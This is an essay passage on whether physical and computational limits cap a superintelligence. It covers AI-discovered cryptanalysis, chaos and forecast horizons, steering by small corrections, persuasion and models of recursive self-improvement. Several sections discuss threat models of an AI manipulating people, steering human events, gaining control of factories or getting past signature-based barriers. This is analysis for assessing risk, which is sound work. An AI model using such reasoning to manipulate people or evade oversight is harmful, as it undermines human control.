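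The model took a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out on his blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) that anyone can check an attack like the one on HAWK by running it, but that a modest speed-up of an impractical attack is much harder to verify.

### The attack on the lattice standards

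In 2024, NIST published two standards that rely on lattices. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a key, and ML-DSA produces signatures. ML-KEM uses a problem called learning with errors, in which an attacker sees many equations about some secret numbers, and each equation has a small random error. Gaussian elimination would solve the equations quickly if they were exact, but each step combines the errors until the result is useless.

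Oded Regev proved in 2005 that anyone who could solve random instances of this problem could use a quantum computer to find approximate solutions to certain problems on every lattice. So random instances are hard if those approximation problems are hard for quantum computers in the worst case. Merkle and Hellman's cipher had no such guarantee. But theorists don't expect these approximation problems to be NP-hard, because the approximations are so loose.

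ML-KEM keeps its keys short by using equations whose coefficients repeat in a pattern. Its designers estimated its security as if the pattern were not there. Their justification, quoted on the cr.yp.to blog (2026), was that the best known attacks did not use it.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by unreleased Claude models, that exploits such structure. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, describes its running time as quasipolynomial, meaning it grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. He recalls asking why people did not accept longer keys in exchange for a problem with less structure, and says he never got an answer that fully made sense to him.

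The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 researchers, examined the result. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), the group called the computation needed to break today's encryption this way "galactic" and estimated that it would take at least a 302-digit number of quantum operations, or about 2^1000. (NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gives 2^1000 as the number of quantum bits instead.) Trying every possible value of the 256-bit key that ML-KEM delivers would take far fewer steps.

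The result matters more for larger versions of the standards. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports the group's view that scaling them up would increase security against quantum computers much more slowly than people had believed. Doubling the length of a key is enough against Grover's algorithm, but larger keys would help less against this attack. As with the refutation of ETH, an asymptotic assumption has probably failed while the instances in use remain as hard as before. The constants may also shrink, and the group expects improvements soon.

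Failed attacks are also evidence that a problem is hard. Anthropic reported no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice cipher, and no better quantum attack on those without the extra structure. The review group, quoted at length in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, considers this meaningful support for the unstructured ciphers. It asked AI companies to publish which systems resisted their models and how much effort they spent on each. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that AI could leave us with real confidence in the hard problems that survive, unless it undermines all of them. This seems right, but the confidence should depend on how much effort went into the attacks, which outsiders mostly can't see.

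### Undisclosed results

Two days later, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies warned that AI companies had disclosed other discoveries that affect the security of some systems in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies added that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes that the agencies did not name the systems. British officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery and saw no immediate threat, according to a report quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

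Nobody has publicly established what the discoveries are. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda infers from the NSA's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He thinks RSA might still do as a stopgap and that the NSA has no new concern about ML-KEM or ML-DSA. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. thezvi reports that Google and Mozilla announced a move away from one common 256-bit curve on 3 December. This fits Valsorda's reading but doesn't confirm it.

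The best published attack on such a curve by an ordinary computer takes about 2^128 steps. If someone has found a practical attack, then a system that much of the internet uses has failed the way SIDH did.

Scott Aaronson's suspicions are weaker evidence than the official statements. Ya Libnan reports that on 25 November he wrote that he was "virtually certain", from several sources he considered reliable, that AI laboratories were withholding cryptographic "bombshells". Five days later, he wrote that he had no specific information about any imminent danger to current encryption, only rumours that he could neither trace nor dismiss. The agencies' statement confirms that unpublished discoveries exist, but not his further prediction, which thezvi quotes, that some of the laboratories' algorithms will break systems in use.

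### Adams's inference from cryptography

Adams argues that serious people mostly don't worry about AI making cryptography useless, because complexity theory is so mathematically solid. He wrote this in April 2026, and by December the US government was telling operators of its most sensitive systems to replace their ciphers faster, partly because of AI. He also gives complexity theory too much credit, since no one has proved that any widely used cipher is hard to break, and even a proof that P ≠ NP would not show this.

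Good ciphers resist attack mostly because of how people make them. Designers choose how to generate the instances, try to remove any structure an attacker could use, and make the keys longer than needed to resist the best known attack. Other people then attack the ciphers for years, and candidates that fail, such as SIKE and HAWK, drop out. Evolution, by contrast, kept proteins that fold reliably, and nobody selects freight routes, drug molecules or engine designs for being hard to find. Adams is right that many natural problems are NP-hard, but the record of ciphers is no evidence that instances of those problems are as hard as finding a key.

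Partial success is also useful for most goals. A drug that works somewhat better than the old one is valuable, and a researcher can learn from a near miss what to try next. A wrong key is useless to an attacker and gives no hint about which key to try next. Few of the things people hope for or fear from a superintelligence consist of breaking cryptography, though some do, such as forging a signature or reading a stored message without its key.

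Adams's practical suggestion, to build barriers around AI out of hard problems, is more promising. Engineers could make a machine ignore certain commands unless they carry a valid signature from a person. If the signature scheme is sound, an AI without the signing key can't forge one, however intelligent it is. But the scheme doesn't restrict what the AI can do without a signature. Real systems also usually fail for reasons other than flawed mathematics. For instance, the flaws that Anthropic's models had earlier found in cryptographic software were programming errors.

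A limit taken from cryptography therefore applies to a goal only if reaching the goal requires solving the hard problem. Suppose someone encrypted a file with a sound cipher and a random 256-bit key, then destroyed every copy of the key and of the original file. A superintelligence that wanted the exact contents would probably never get them. But if the file contained one company's battery design, and the superintelligence wanted to design a better battery, it could ignore the file and work on batteries.

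## Judging limits on prediction: chaos, control and planning

Chaos limits how far ahead an agent can forecast, because a long-range forecast of a chaotic system requires knowing its present state more precisely than anyone can measure it. Reasoning can't replace the missing measurements, just as unlimited computing power can't break a one-time pad, whose encrypted text leaves out the information an attacker needs. This limit therefore doesn't depend on P ≠ NP, and no better algorithm can remove it. But an argument that chaos limits what a superintelligence can achieve also has to show that the superintelligence needs those forecasts to reach its goals.

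### The prediction horizon

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. This is called sensitive dependence on initial conditions. A simple example is to double a number between 0 and 1, drop the whole-number part, and repeat. Starting from 0.2, the sequence is 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and so on. Starting from 0.2001, it is 0.4002, 0.8004, 0.6008, 0.2016. The difference doubles each time, so after 12 steps the first sequence is at 0.2 and the second is at 0.6096.

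To find out how long a forecast stays useful, let d₀ be the error in the starting state and T the Lyapunov time, in which a small error grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. After time t, the error is

d(t) = d₀ · e^(t/T).

If D is the largest error we can tolerate, the forecast is useful until d(t) = D. Taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

t = T · ln(D/d₀).

In the doubling example, T is about 1.44 steps. With an initial error of 0.0001 and a tolerance of 0.4, the horizon is 1.44 × ln 4000, or about 12 steps.

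This formula doesn't include the computer's speed. A faster machine can run a more detailed model or combine more measurements, but once the remaining error comes from the measurements themselves, more speed only produces the same forecast sooner. With an NP-hard problem, by contrast, the agent has all the information but may lack the time to use it.

Better measurements extend the prediction horizon, but slowly. Measuring ten times more precisely adds 2.3 Lyapunov times, and measuring a million times more precisely adds about 14. The length of a Lyapunov time varies widely between systems. For the orbits of the planets it is about five million years, so chaos doesn't stop astronomers from predicting eclipses centuries ahead. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), from the research group AI Impacts, puts the Lyapunov time at less than a second for chaos in networks of neurons, and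 at probably more than 100,000 years for the slow movement of rock in the Earth's mantle. Knowing that a system is chaotic is therefore not enough to know how far ahead an agent can predict it.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Jeffrey Heninger (2023) of AI Impacts worked out the prediction horizon for a simplified pinball machine. It has three round disks at the corners of a triangle, each with radius R = 2 cm and separated by gaps of L = 5 cm. The ball moves without friction and loses no speed when it bounces. The player tries to keep it between the disks for as long as possible.

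Suppose two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart.

1. They hit the disk at slightly different places. Because the disk is round, its surface faces in slightly different directions there, and the angle between those directions is at least d/R.
2. Bouncing doubles this angle, so the balls leave on paths that differ by at least 2d/R.
3. When they have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least 2Ld/R apart.

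With these measurements, 2L/R is 5, so the error grows at least fivefold with each bounce. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of at least 5^12, or about 2.4 × 10^8. An initial error the size of an atom, 10^−10 metres, would grow to 2.4 cm or more. One ball could hit the middle of a disk while the other missed it.

The table shows how many bounces it takes, at fivefold growth, for the error to reach the radius of a disk.

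| Initial error | Bounces until the error is 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
| 10^−10 metres (an atom) | 11.9 |
| 10^−13 metres | 16.2 |

Measuring a thousand times more precisely always adds about four bounces.

Heninger cites Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to say that nobody can fix the ball's position more precisely than the width of an atom, even in principle. Under this principle, the more precisely an object's position is fixed, the less precisely its speed can be. But the effect gets weaker as objects get heavier, and a pinball weighs about 80 grams. If it moves at a metre a second, the best compromise between the two uncertainties leaves an error of roughly 10^−17 metres, which is much smaller than an atom. That error would take about 22 bounces to grow to 2 cm, and air molecules and vibrating atoms in the disks would ruin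 the forecast before then.

So 12 bounces is not a fundamental limit, but making the initial error ten million times smaller adds only ten bounces, which supports Heninger's main point. Forecasting 100 bounces would require an initial error of about 10^−72 metres, which no amount of intelligence will make possible.

### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

The weather is the usual example of chaos, and its prediction horizon is harder to establish. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar limit of about two weeks to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. The limit was extrapolated from an early computer model of the atmosphere in which small errors doubled every five days.

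People more often credit Edward Lorenz, whose 1969 argument has a stronger conclusion. Lorenz proposed that small disturbances grow faster than large ones. An error about a single cloud spoils the forecast for its surroundings within an hour or so, while an error about a storm system takes days to spread. If so, the formula for the horizon gives too long a time, because the Lyapunov time shrinks as the errors get smaller.

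Suppose, for illustration, that an error takes five days to spread from weather patterns half the size of a continent to patterns the size of a continent. Suppose also that each time we halve the size of the patterns, this step takes 0.63 times as long, as it would in a standard theory of turbulence. An error that starts at the tiniest scale then reaches the largest one within

5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 5/(1 − 0.63), or about 13.5 days.

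Under these assumptions, better instruments could never push the horizon past 13.5 days. Meteorologists call this the "real" butterfly effect. Simulations give slightly longer limits. Vonich and Hakim cite one in which reducing today's initial errors tenfold extends useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. In others they cite, errors level off after 17 days outside the tropics and after more than 20 days in the tropics.

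Vonich and Hakim then challenged the limit with GraphCast, a Google DeepMind forecasting model trained on decades of weather records. They searched for starting conditions that would have produced better forecasts of past weather.

1. Start from the best available record of the atmosphere on some date in 2020, and run the model forward.
2. Compare the forecast with what the weather actually did.
3. Work backwards through the model to find how each number in the starting conditions would have to change to reduce the error, and change them all slightly.
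4. Repeat this many times, first for a two-day forecast and then for longer and longer ones.

Vonich and Hakim did this for 732 starting times. The error after ten days fell by 86 per cent on average, and by at least 77 per cent in every case. For 61 of the cases, they optimized over 32 days, and forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns remained useful for 27.5 days. The changes to the starting conditions were about as large as the typical errors in weather records. They concluded that the atmosphere may be predictable for much longer than two weeks, at least on large scales.

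Nobody can forecast this way, because the search uses the weather of the following weeks. Some of the search's changes to the starting conditions also apparently compensated for GraphCast's own mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the improved conditions to a different model, Pangu-Weather, its error on day four fell by only 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast.

Their later paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), strengthens this suspicion. They kept the starting conditions fixed and adjusted the model for each of 36 dates. A correction with about 90,000 adjustable numbers, compared with the model's 36.7 million, reduced the ten-day error about as much as new starting conditions did. In another test, they accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it improved the forecasts of both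 GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. GraphCast's forecasts then improved by 31 per cent instead of 79, and Pangu-Weather's by 21 per cent instead of 14. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that the 30-day result is evidence of a longer limit, because they can't tell where meaningful correction ends and overfitting begins.

Machine-learned models may also lack the mechanism thought to limit prediction, which is the rapid growth of small errors. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) reports that the smallest initial differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in two physics-based models, but not in any of the AI models tested. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) compares four further AI systems with a physics-based one and finds that the AI systems forecast skilfully but do not reproduce the fast early growth of small-scale errors well.

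Vonich and Hakim had suggested that small-scale errors may hardly affect large-scale weather, in which case leaving them out would do no harm. They pointed out that their forecasts matched the real atmosphere, not just another simulation. But they got that match through a search that used the weather being forecast, so two weeks or slightly more is still the best-supported estimate of how far ahead detailed forecasts can reach. This limit is less certain than the one for pinball, which can be derived with a few lines of geometry.

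### From unpredictability to a ceiling

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses chaos to argue for a general limit on superintelligence. It assumes a superintelligence with unlimited cognitive ability or computing power that still has to obey the laws of physics, so any limit on it would also apply to weaker systems. The argument has four steps.

1. Every measurement, theory and calculation contains some error, and part of that error is impossible to remove.
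2. In a chaotic system, the error grows exponentially until the forecast is useless.
3. No intelligence can therefore make reliable forecasts beyond a certain horizon.
4. Without better forecasts to plan with, intelligence becomes much less useful.

The first three steps are sound, and they are enough to establish the claim in the paper's title. Heninger and Johnson also ask how far a machine could surpass human ability. They distinguish tasks that people already do almost perfectly, such as tic-tac-toe, from tasks so hard that even a superintelligence would do badly. They argue that chaos puts some tasks in the second group. They accept that a machine could undoubtedly do far better than people at many tasks.

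AI Impacts also applies chaos theory to the human brain. If chaos in neurons has a Lyapunov time of less than a second, even the most accurate possible copy of a brain would soon stop behaving like the original. AI Impacts infers that a superintelligence might find it harder to manipulate people, because it could not test its words on a simulation of the listener. It also rejects a story in which an AI makes a remark to its operator, who then speaks to someone else in a slightly different tone, starting a long chain of such events that ends with the AI in control of deadly factories.

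That objection to the story is convincing. No agent could foresee the whole chain, and one unexpected phone call would break it. But chaotic neurons alone are not enough to support the argument about manipulation. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) concedes that the strong version of the claim is clearly false, because people can predict some human behaviour long in advance. For instance, most office workers will be at work next Tuesday, whatever their individual neurons do.

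### Plans that don't need a long forecast

Critics mostly object to the fourth step. An agent can do well in a chaotic system without predicting it in detail.

One way is to rely on statistics. A casino can't predict where a roulette ball will land, but on a wheel with 37 numbers it keeps an average of 1/37 of the money people bet. If customers place a million separate one-euro bets on red or black, the casino can expect to earn about €27,000, give or take a thousand or two. Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable, and that a superintelligence might be better than people at predicting them. They add that in more complicated systems the statistics may themselves change unpredictably, as if the odds of the roulette wheel drifted.

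An agent can also choose plans that avoid the chaotic part of a system. In the forum discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one commenter suggests that you would ask a superintelligent adviser for a plan that solves your problem rather than a prediction of the unpredictable, and that a good adviser would find a plan that doesn't depend on such predictions. For example, nobody can forecast the date of a hurricane ten years ahead, but a government can change its taxes and insurance rules so that fewer people live on exposed coasts.

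Pinball, Heninger's example, works this way. Professional players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them. They avoid the parts of the machine where the ball bounces unpredictably. A reply to *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, the forum version of Heninger's page, quotes a claim that professionals can keep a ball in play for days and stop mainly because they get tired. Even if that is exaggerated, the 12-bounce limit on prediction has little effect on how many points a good player scores.

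Another reply makes the same point about Go. In many positions from games between professionals, a strong program can't predict the winner with certainty, but it still beats professionals, so its uncertainty about other people's games doesn't limit its own play.

However, avoiding chaos requires a better option. A commenter on the pinball page notes that even a perfect Go player would lose to an average person who started with enough extra stones. Similarly, every route to a superintelligence's goal might depend on something unpredictable, or it might lack the tools for the routes that don't.

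Critics also object that people have travelled to the moon and survived in Antarctica while living in the same chaotic world. Neither should have been possible if chaos made intelligence much less useful for planning. This is a good objection to the general claim, but Heninger and Johnson could retreat to the narrower claim that people have already found most of the plans that avoid chaos, leaving little for a superintelligence to find. That claim would be about how much technology is left to discover, and chaos theory provides no evidence for it.

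AI Impacts lists several of these limits itself. It is hard to prove that systems with many variables are chaotic, and engineers can sometimes remove the chaos, control it or make it irrelevant. AI Impacts concludes that some systems will turn out to be truly unpredictable, but that not all chaotic systems will.

### Steering with small corrections

Control is the most important of these exceptions, because a system that is sensitive to small errors is also sensitive to small pushes. Suppose a player could measure the pinball's position to within 0.1 millimetres and nudge it towards a chosen path. For simplicity, assume the error grows exactly fivefold at each bounce.

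1. After a nudge, the ball is at most 0.1 mm from the chosen path, because the player can't see any smaller error.
2. After the next bounce, it is at most 0.5 mm away.
3. The player measures it again and nudges it back. The nudge never has to be larger than 0.6 mm.

The player can repeat this indefinitely, and the ball never strays by more than half a millimetre. Without corrections, the player could use the same measurement to forecast only about three bounces. The error grows the longer the player waits between corrections.

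| Bounces between corrections | Largest error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 mm |
| 2 | 2.5 mm |
| 3 | 12.5 mm |
| 4 | 62.5 mm (more than the radius of a disk, so the ball is lost) |

This settles a disagreement in the forum discussions about whether control requires prediction. One reviewer of the pinball page writes that how hard something is to predict is unrelated to how hard it is to control. On the other page, a commenter answers a similar claim by saying that no agent can control a system beyond its ability to predict it. In the pinball example, the player has to predict, but only as far as the next correction.

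In 1990, Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how to use only tiny adjustments to hold a chaotic system close to a repeating pattern that it would otherwise soon leave. NASA engineers had already exploited sensitivity to small changes in the early 1980s, when they redirected the spacecraft ISEE-3, which had little fuel left, to a comet with small engine burns and several passes by the moon.

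Speed can make up for poor forecasts. A long reply to *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* explains that the hot plasma in an experimental fusion reactor would escape within milliseconds on its own, but fast and fairly simple control systems hold it in place. Sometimes control requires no measurement. An upside-down pendulum normally falls over, but it stays up if its pivot vibrates quickly enough. The same reply argues that fast control, accurate prediction and strong intervention can partly replace one another. An agent that reacts quickly can therefore manage with rough forecasts and weak pushes.

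AI Impacts says that people can partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, but that continued control would require adjusting their actions every day as new errors grew. It would also require measurements and equipment over a large area. A small push could in principle redirect a storm, but that is of little use to an agent that can't measure the air precisely enough to know where to push.

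Several commenters on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* point out further limits. If the agent loses contact with the system, its influence soon disappears. Other agents can also push back, and if they react faster, they may be able to counteract a much cleverer plan. They can make themselves harder to predict by basing their decisions on random numbers.

A superintelligence that wanted to steer human events would therefore have to keep observing and acting for as long as its plan lasted. This would give people more chances to notice it and cut it off than a single well-chosen remark would. But companies, armies and governments also carry out their plans this way, so having to keep observing and acting doesn't much limit what an agent can achieve while it remains connected.

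### Does intelligence pay less over long horizons?

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman make a related argument about business and politics in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They claim that the returns to processing information diminish as plans reach further ahead, and that large systems full of people become unpredictable at some horizon, beyond which a sophisticated forecast is no better than a simple rule of thumb. They don't claim that societies are chaotic in the strict mathematical sense.

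Barak and Edelman conclude that an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive, because other people can test a bridge design or a program now, while the value of a company's strategy becomes clear only after years. They imagine a company run by people, with help from AI engineers and advisers, competing with a company run entirely by AI. They expect the AI-run company to have no decisive advantage, because its better long-term planning would help it little.

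The evidence is Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance examination. The average score is 5 and the standard deviation is 2.

| Occupation | Average score | Annual earnings (Swedish kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640,000 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802,000 |
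| Mayors | 6.2 | 679,000 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046,000 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 675,000 |

Leaders score lower than doctors, although many leaders earn more. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, companies and countries would choose leaders from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above average.

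The data can't support that much. The highest possible score is 9, only two standard deviations above average, so no occupation could average three standard deviations above it. Chief executives' scores also rise with company size, from 5.8 to 6.7, and the largest companies presumably plan furthest ahead.

AI Impacts offers another explanation for the table. If leaders also need charisma or other skills, and few people have all of them, companies will accept somewhat lower test scores to get those other skills. The scores would then look the same even if intelligence were very useful for long-term planning. AI Impacts also objects that working out good rules of thumb for an unpredictable system is itself difficult. The benefit of additional intelligence should decline in such a system, but the skill needed to perform as well as possible should not.

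AI Impacts nevertheless thinks Barak and Edelman have found something interesting. It concludes that the gap between a superintelligence and people with AI tools may be smaller than one would expect, but that nothing in the argument shows it to be close to zero. This seems right. Barak and Edelman give good reasons to doubt that any agent could carry out a fixed ten-year plan full of moves and counter-moves, but a chief executive doesn't have to follow such a plan. An AI in the same job could revise its strategy every day, as the pinball player corrects the ball, and would need to be better than its rivals only over the next few weeks or months. Whether many small advantages of this kind add up to a large one is a separate question, discussed in the next section.

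### Forecasting and persuasion

In an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that computers beat people at chess mainly because people calculate slowly, and that speed matters in few other intellectual tasks. For many of the rest, they think people are already close to the best possible performance, because what remains is "irreducible error". They make the testable prediction that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

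For forecasts, we can write down what irreducible error means. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Lower scores are better. Suppose that, given the available information, an event has probability p, and a forecaster says q. The forecaster's average score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Skill can reduce only the second term. If p is 0.7, even the best forecast scores 0.21 on average. Someone who says 0.6 scores 0.22, so a perfect forecaster would do only slightly better.

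But p depends on what the forecaster knows. A commenter on the pinball page says a coin toss is pure chance for most people but not for a robot watching with a high-speed camera. Similarly, an AI that read every local newspaper before an election might be almost certain of an outcome to which other forecasters gave a probability of 0.7. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction therefore requires that trained people already use nearly all the relevant information, which is much harder to establish than the unpredictability of elections.

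ForecastBench, an ongoing contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute, directly compares people's forecasts with those of language models. Its questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so the models can't have seen the answers in training. In October 2025, superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, scored 0.081 after an adjustment for question difficulty, and the best language model scored 0.101. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent would give 0.25 before the adjustment. The models were improving by about 0.016 a year, a rate that would close the gap around the end of 2026.

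Those results are compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, and a tie between the models and the superforecasters would be too. If good human forecasters are close to the limit, the models' progress should slow as they approach the superforecasters' score of 0.081. A model that scored well below 0.081 on the same questions would show that much of the remaining error was reducible.

Narayanan and Kapoor criticize persuasion tests in which the listener has nothing at stake, such as asking people whether they believe a claim after talking to an AI. They also discount an experiment in which people could give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily.

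More recent evidence makes it hard to argue that people are close to the limit of persuasion in general. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. But giving to charity is not clearly against a person's interests, so this doesn't refute the narrower prediction. Getting someone to donate is also much easier than getting them to hand over a password or sabotage their employer.

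The result counts against the idea that chaotic brains protect people from manipulation. A persuader can listen to each reply and adjust what it says next, without simulating anyone's neurons. This is another case of steering by small corrections. An AI that talks to millions of people can also succeed without knowing how any particular person will respond. If it gets 3% of listeners to do what it wants instead of 1%, that is 20,000 more people per million.

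## Estimating what a small advantage is worth

In the earlier scheduling example, a million times more computing power only raised the number of jobs from 40 to 60. Complexity theory gives the size of the instance an agent can solve, but not the value of solving a larger one. That value depends on the agent's rivals and on whether each gain makes the next one easier to get, so someone arguing for a ceiling can't conclude from this increase alone that the extra power matters little. People argue most about an AI that helps to design better AIs, because each better AI might make the next one easier to design.

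### Naam's model of self-improvement

In two 2014 guest posts on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog, Ramez Naam argued that such gains would soon run out. Hertling's *The singularity is still closer than it appears* (2014) recommends both posts before disagreeing with them. Naam was arguing against a "hard takeoff", in which an AI builds a more intelligent one, which does the same in less time, so that machines far surpass people almost at once. He objected that the difficulty of most interesting problems grows much faster than their size. In computational chemistry, for example, even the fastest approximate methods take time proportional to the square of the problem's size.

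Naam wrote, by analogy, that if designing intelligence is an N² problem, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design one only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. That figure, √2/2 or about 0.71, can't be right. *Complexity no Bar to AI* objects that the AI could easily copy itself and get a successor 100 per cent as intelligent. *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam's corrected version of the post, multiplies by √2 instead. The next AI is then 40 per cent more intelligent than the first, and the one after that improves on its predecessor by only 19 per cent. Over successive generations, intelligence approaches a limit of twice that of the first AI.

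Naam's follow-up post, "Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye", includes a reader's graph with more explicit assumptions. Intelligence means the ability to do AI research, and a builder with intelligence 1 can build an AI with intelligence 2. If the difficulty of building an AI grows as the square of its intelligence, we can calculate how intelligent each later AI would be.

1. Building intelligence I has difficulty I², so the original team, with intelligence 1, can manage a difficulty of 2² = 4.
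2. A builder with intelligence I can manage I times as much, or 4I.
3. The next AI therefore satisfies I(next)² = 4I, which gives I(next) = 2·√I.

Starting from 1, the sequence goes 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and converges to 4, because 2·√4 = 4. The steps from 2 to 2.83 and from 2.83 to 3.36 are the gains of about 40 and 19 per cent in the corrected post. These figures follow from Naam's stated assumptions, and nobody has measured whether AI research gets harder at this rate.

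If every builder has k times the resources, each can manage a difficulty of 4kI, so I(next) = 2·√(kI) and the limit is 4k. The table applies the same reasoning to other assumptions about difficulty.

| Difficulty of building intelligence I | Limit | Limit with ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|
| I | none (doubles each time) | none |
| I^1.1 | 2,048 | 2 × 10^13 |
| I^1.5 | 8 | 800 |
| I² | 4 | 40 |
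| I³ | 2.8 | 8.9 |
| e^I | 3.1 | 6.1 |

The table supports Naam's claim that there is no takeoff unless the difficulty is linear or very close to it. But the answer depends almost entirely on the exponent, and his evidence for an exponent of two is an analogy with chemistry. People who expect a takeoff also rely on a weakly supported assumption. *Why AI may not foom* quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's "proportionality thesis", that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, and turns it into an equation for exponential growth. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the case for very rapid growth rests on assumptions like this one without enough support.

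### Scarce computers, cheap copies and an undefined unit

Naam's curves include hardware that the AI designs for itself, but leave out the faster chips that everyone else develops in the meantime. Branwen objects that an AI doesn't have to keep working with the same amount of computation. Suppose each AI can obtain resources in proportion to its intelligence, so that k = I. Then I(next) = 2·√(I · I) = 2I, and intelligence doubles each time even though difficulty grows as the square. If difficulty grows exponentially instead, the same rule leads to a limit of about 5.4.

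This objection fails if chips or electricity are scarce. An AI might be clever enough to use a hundred more data centres and still have to wait for someone to build them.

A shortage of computers also weakens Branwen's point about copying. A world-class Go player takes at least 15 years to train, while anyone with the files can copy a Go program. But each running copy needs a computer, so in Naam's model adding copies only increases k. When computers are scarce, copying doesn't provide an unlimited workforce, but it still guarantees that a successor is no less intelligent than the original, and it lets the best program replace weaker ones on existing machines.

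Branwen's other two objections hold even if resources are fixed. One is that a finite limit may lie far above human ability. In his first post, Naam compares the AI with the entire team that built it, which he says could involve tens of thousands of people. If the team's research ability counts as 1, a limit of 4 means a single system with four times the ability of the whole team. Such a system could change the world a great deal even without a takeoff.

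Branwen also compares cats with people. A cat has about 760 million neurons and a person has about 86 billion, or 113 times as many. Each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, yet only people came to dominate the planet. The comparison makes it plausible that gains can have large consequences even when returns diminish. But neuron counts are a poor measure of ability, since elephants have about three times as many neurons as people do.

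No one has defined a unit of intelligence either. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from the research group Forethought, uses chess ratings to illustrate the problem. If a program gains 100 rating points every year, its rating grows linearly, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a factor of 1.8 a year. Both descriptions of its progress are correct, so when Naam's curve flattens between 3.36 and 4, we can't tell whether the remaining gain is trivial or enormous until someone says what an AI at those levels could do.

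### How small edges add up

Chess ratings also allow an exact calculation of what an edge is worth. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the expected score per game is

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Branwen's example uses Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of about 2882 and the 2016 rating of the program Komodo, 3358. The lead is 476 points, so the program's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−476/400)), or about 0.94.

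Suppose the program and Carlsen play a best-of-five match, ignoring draws and treating the games as independent. If p is the program's chance of winning a game and q = 1 − p, its chance of winning the match is p³(1 + 3q + 6q²), or about 0.998. Carlsen would win about one game in 16, but only about one match in 500. Much smaller advantages also grow over enough games.

| Rating lead | Chance of winning one game | Best of 5 | Best of 101 |
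|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.998 |
| 476 | 0.94 | 0.998 | almost 1 |

Real matches differ from this calculation. Strong players often draw. Programs get their ratings mostly from games against other programs, so those ratings are only roughly comparable with human ones. Games also aren't independent if the loser can find a weakness, like the one in KataGo, and exploit it again.

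Small advantages grow even faster when they multiply. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, 82 improvements together made training 33 times faster, an average gain of 4.4 per cent each. METR, a research group that assesses the risks of advanced AI, estimated that a gain of one per cent took roughly 16 hours of human work, mostly on ideas that failed, though it calls this estimate very uncertain.

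Reliability compounds in the same way. Suppose a plan has 200 steps and fails if any step fails. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and one that does so 99.9 per cent of the time would be hard to tell apart by watching a single step, but the first completes the plan 13 per cent of the time and the second 82 per cent.

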